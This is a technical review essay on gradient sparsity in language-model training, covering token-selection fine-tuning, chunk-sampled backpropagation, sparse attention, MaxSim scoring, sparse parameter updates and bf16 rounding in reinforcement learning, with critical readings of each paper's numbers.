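Backpropagation needs the activations from the forward pass, and the memory for storing them grows with the length of the text. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (Simoulin, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces TokenTune, a method that reduces this memory use. TokenTune runs the full forward pass but stores activations only at a random subset of positions. The backward pass treats the hidden states at all other positions as constants.

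When TokenTune trains a model to predict text, it also drops the losses at the positions it didn't select. If it selects "Messi" and "for", three of the ten terms in the training gradient remain. Two are own-loss terms. The third links the loss at "for" to the computation at "Messi", but excludes any paths that pass through "plays". In a long text, selecting 30% of the positions keeps about 9% of the terms. Myopic training keeps every own-loss term and drops all the others.

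With TokenTune and 16 selected positions, BERT-large scored an average of 82.1 on seven language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.8 for full fine-tuning. But the texts in these tasks averaged only 32 tokens, and in two of the tasks they averaged fewer than 14, so TokenTune must have dropped none of the gradient on many texts. In a separate test of BERT-base on two tasks, the average score was 84.8 with 4 positions, 88.4 with 32 and 88.8 with 64.

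For Llama2-7B and texts of 2,048 tokens, reducing the number of selected positions from 2,046 to 256 lowered memory use from 89 to 64 GiB. With QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights and trains only small added matrices, memory use fell from 49 to 12 GiB.

The loss in accuracy is harder to judge in Llama2-7B. The model averaged 60.7 on five benchmarks before fine-tuning and 61.2 after TokenTune with 30% of positions. LoRA, which also trains small added matrices but doesn't compress the weights, reached 62.2 alone and 62.1 with TokenTune. Even LoRA alone raised the average by only 1.5 points, so these benchmarks would hardly reveal a loss in learning.

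TokenTune selects positions at random, and its results suggest that different positions provide overlapping training signals. A random sample of positions may then be enough, much as a small batch of texts can replace a large one. Because the selection is random, the results don't show that a few positions have most of the gradient.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) selects the last positions of each text instead of random ones. The table shows average accuracy and total GPU memory. The first four rows are for full fine-tuning.

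| Task | All positions | Last 10 | Last 100 | Last 300 | Memory, all → last 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 83.1% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 95 → 89 GB |
| Mathematics | 82.9% | 39.9% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 95 → 88 GB |
| Questions about images | 72.8% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 168 → 140 GB |
| Questions about videos | 60.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 58.8% | 113 → 109 GB |
| Questions about videos, LoRA | 57.9% | 53.1% | 49.7% | 54.0% | 57 → 52 GB |

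Three hundred positions were enough for the first three tasks. Full fine-tuning on videos needed 500, and LoRA on videos never did as well as training through all positions. When few positions were used, selecting the last ones worked much better than TokenTune's random choice. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 92% with the last 100 positions and 76% with 100 random ones. With 900 positions, the two methods did equally well.

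Kowsher and Chen explain this with a theory in which later positions have a greater capacity to drive fine-tuning. One of its conditions is that a single linear map recovers the hidden state at each position from the state at the next one, for every text. They report an almost perfect fit. But their test on LLaMA-3-8B used 512 training examples, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. With so few examples, some linear map will nearly always fit exactly. (The theory also requires a map that doesn't lengthen vectors, which is not automatic.)

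They also report that the gradient at a single position has an effective rank of only 1.5 to 3.9 in RoBERTa-base. Effective rank has the same weakness as the effective number of positions, since reaching 95% of the total still took between 215 and 340 directions, out of at most 500.

A simpler explanation is that the answer comes at the end of each text, so the useful losses are at the last positions. The number of positions needed did grow with the length of the answers. A random selection would miss most of the answer tokens, which could explain TokenTune's poor results with few positions. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the losses on all answer tokens and vary only which earlier positions receive gradient from them.

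### Sampling chunks of a long text

SeCO, a method introduced in *Training Long-Context LLMs Efficiently via Chunk-wise Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), saves memory without dropping any gradient. It splits a long text into chunks and first runs the model over all of them, storing only the keys and values. It then goes through the chunks from last to first, recomputing one at a time and backpropagating that chunk's loss together with the gradient that its keys and values have received from later chunks. This gives the exact gradient of the summed loss. SeCO took about 30% longer than ordinary training, but on a GPU with 24 GB of memory it raised the maximum text length for training an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000.

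A faster version, SpaCO, backpropagates through a random sample of $t$ out of $k$ chunks. This would distort the gradient without a correction. A chunk's own loss counts whenever the sample includes that chunk, which has probability $t/k$. Gradient from a later chunk's loss to an earlier chunk counts only if the sample includes both, which has probability

$$\frac{t(t-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

With 16 of 128 chunks, these probabilities are 12.5% and 1.5%, so cross-chunk gradient would be underweighted by a factor of about 8.5 relative to own-loss gradient. To compensate, SpaCO multiplies the gradient by $k/t$, here 8, each time it passes from one chunk to another.

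The corrected estimate is only approximately unbiased, though Li and colleagues call it unbiased. A path with two such steps needs a factor of 76 but gets 64, and a path through more than 16 chunks is always dropped. Li and colleagues also capped the factor at 2 in their experiments to reduce noise, which leaves gradient between two chunks with only about a quarter of its proper weight.

Even so, sampling one chunk in eight while extending LLaMA3-8B's context from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised the loss by less than 0.1. SpaCO was up to three times as fast as SeCO. The small increase in loss fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 performs only slightly worse on ordinary text without any cross-position gradient. But average loss over books is a weak test of long-range learning, and performance might drop more on a task that depends on a passage many chunks back.

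### Tokens that sparse attention skips

TokenTune and SpaCO discard nonzero gradient, whereas sparse attention skips only gradient that is exactly zero, because its forward pass ignores the same tokens. A common design divides the text into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and lets each query attend only to the blocks whose averages match it best. For that query, every token in the other blocks has an attention weight of zero, so its value and score gradients, which are proportional to that weight, are also zero.

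The skipped token may still receive gradient from other queries or heads, or through a different layer. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another effect of skipping tokens. In full attention, raising one token's weight lowers all the others, so training pushes the weights of irrelevant tokens towards zero. A model that always skips those tokens is trained less to give them low weight, which becomes a problem if it later uses full attention.

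Their method, Sparse Sparse Attention, chooses full or sparse attention at random for each training step. In every layer, it also computes the output of the other kind of attention and adds a penalty for the difference between the two outputs. They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In the table, MoBA is a method that trains with sparse attention only. Sparse inference lets each query attend to at most 256 tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

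| Training | Benchmark average, full inference | Benchmark average, sparse inference | Perplexity, full inference | Perplexity, sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 60.0 | 59.6 | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| MoBA | 58.9 | 58.7 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| SSA | 60.4 | 60.3 | 15.3 | 16.0 |

MoBA's perplexity was slightly worse when it attended to every token than when it attended to only 256, as you'd expect of a model that hasn't learned to ignore irrelevant text. The difference was larger in a test that required finding one sentence in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With full inference, and after extra training on long texts, MoBA found the sentence 45% of the time, SSA 93% and the ordinary model 98%. With sparse inference, SSA found it only 34% of the time.

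The missing gradient may not be what limits MoBA. In smaller models, Shen and colleagues tried alternating between full and sparse attention without the penalty. All tokens then received gradient in about half of the steps, but perplexity was 24.48, almost the same as MoBA's 24.51, and the benchmark average was slightly lower. Most of SSA's advantage depended on the penalty, which makes full attention more concentrated.

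Other methods change how a model selects the blocks. DeepSeek's DSA trains its sparse attention to imitate full attention, and HySparse reuses the blocks that were important in an earlier full-attention layer. DashAttention selects blocks with a function called entmax instead of selecting a fixed number. Entmax can give some blocks a weight of exactly zero and lets gradient reach the selection step, but blocks with zero weight still get no gradient through entmax.

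### Scoring by maximum or by mean

The way a model scores its output can also make some gradients exactly zero. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether two passages have the same author. The loss depends on a similarity score between the passages, not on a predicted token. One kind of model averages the final hidden states in each passage and compares the averages. In a passage of $m$ tokens, each token gets the same gradient, $1/m$ of the gradient at the average, so the effective number of positions is $m$.

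The other kind, called MaxSim, finds the best match in the second passage for each token in the first, and adds up the similarities. A token in the second passage gets no gradient if it isn't the best match for any token in the first. Kulumba and colleagues say that most tokens get none, but by their definition of the score this can be true only of the second passage, because every token in the first has a best match and so contributes to the sum. These gradients are zero only at the encoder's final output, since attention spreads the gradient to other positions in the layers below.

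The MaxSim and averaging models started from the same pretrained model and used the same data and loss, but MaxSim retrieved 48.5% of the correct passages in its top 20, and averaging retrieved 12.1%. Patching experiments suggested that the averaging model gathers information about the author by its early to middle layers, and the MaxSim model does so later. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. But averaging also discards information in the forward pass, such as which token had which features, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to sparse gradients.

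### Few parameters with large gradients

Gradients can also be spread unevenly over a model's parameters. In *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) examined the gradient of one layer of RoBERTa-Large on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the pretrained model, 1% of the entries accounted for 99% of the gradient's norm, and the rest were small but not zero. The gradient was much more even when the same architecture had random weights. These gradients came from batches of examples.

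The fine-tuning method SIFT picks the parameters with the largest gradients in the first batch and trains only those. With 0.8 million trainable parameters out of 355 million, it averaged 88.6 on eight language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training 5% of the parameters reduced memory from 111 to 51 GiB. The saving comes from storing fewer gradients and less optimiser data. SIFT still backpropagates through the whole model, so it doesn't reduce the memory for activations.

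Choosing the entries by gradient helped only slightly. On two of the tasks, SIFT averaged 88.0, while training the same number of randomly chosen entries in the same matrices averaged 86.5. A model can therefore adapt well when only a few parameters are trained, even if those parameters don't receive an unusually large share of the gradient.

### Sparse updates from dense gradients

A concentrated gradient can still produce a spread-out update, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, does the reverse and produces sparse updates from dense gradients.

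*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96% of the parameters had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The parameters that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had 99.2 to 99.8% of full rank on average. When the researchers repeated the training and updated only these parameters, the resulting model was nearly identical and scored slightly higher.

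Their explanation is that a model needs to change little when it learns from text to which it already assigns high probability. Consistent with this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the parameters unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. They also suggested that most parameters in one model never received an update.

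Later measurements show that those parameters do get a gradient. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared, which couldn't happen if the gradients were zero. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, although about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same.

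The cause is rounding. Training usually keeps a precise copy of the weights in fp32 but runs the model on a copy in the coarser format bf16. Rounding to bf16 hides changes to a weight $w$ that are smaller than about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is 0.000078. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam update is about 26 times smaller than that. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the parameters that changed in fp32 after one step also changed in bf16.

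This also makes the result of the experiment with frozen parameters less surprising. Most of those parameters had never changed enough to alter the bf16 model, so freezing them had little effect on the model.

Rounding probably explains only part of this. Small changes add up in the fp32 copy, so a parameter that kept moving in one direction would eventually cross the threshold. Zhu and colleagues also found that separate training runs from the same model tended to change the same parameters. In one block, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates, because the overlap disappears when they rotate the weights in a way that preserves the model's function. But smaller weights have lower rounding thresholds, and a rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding could account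 for part of the overlap.

The hidden updates matter for learning. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one training step on a set of 64 logic puzzles raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the model ran in fp32, while the bf16 model was still at 19% after three steps. Over longer runs, the bf16 model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 copy. Without an fp32 copy, rounding erases the small changes permanently, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training then needs a larger learning rate.

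Gao and Gao's remedy is to round at random. A weight 30% of the way from one bf16 value to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so even a tiny update has the right effect on average. They also compute the loss on the rounded copy, because several runs collapsed without this step. In 25 paired runs, the new method was ahead by more than one percentage point in 18 and behind by more than one point in one. The average gain was 6.1 points.
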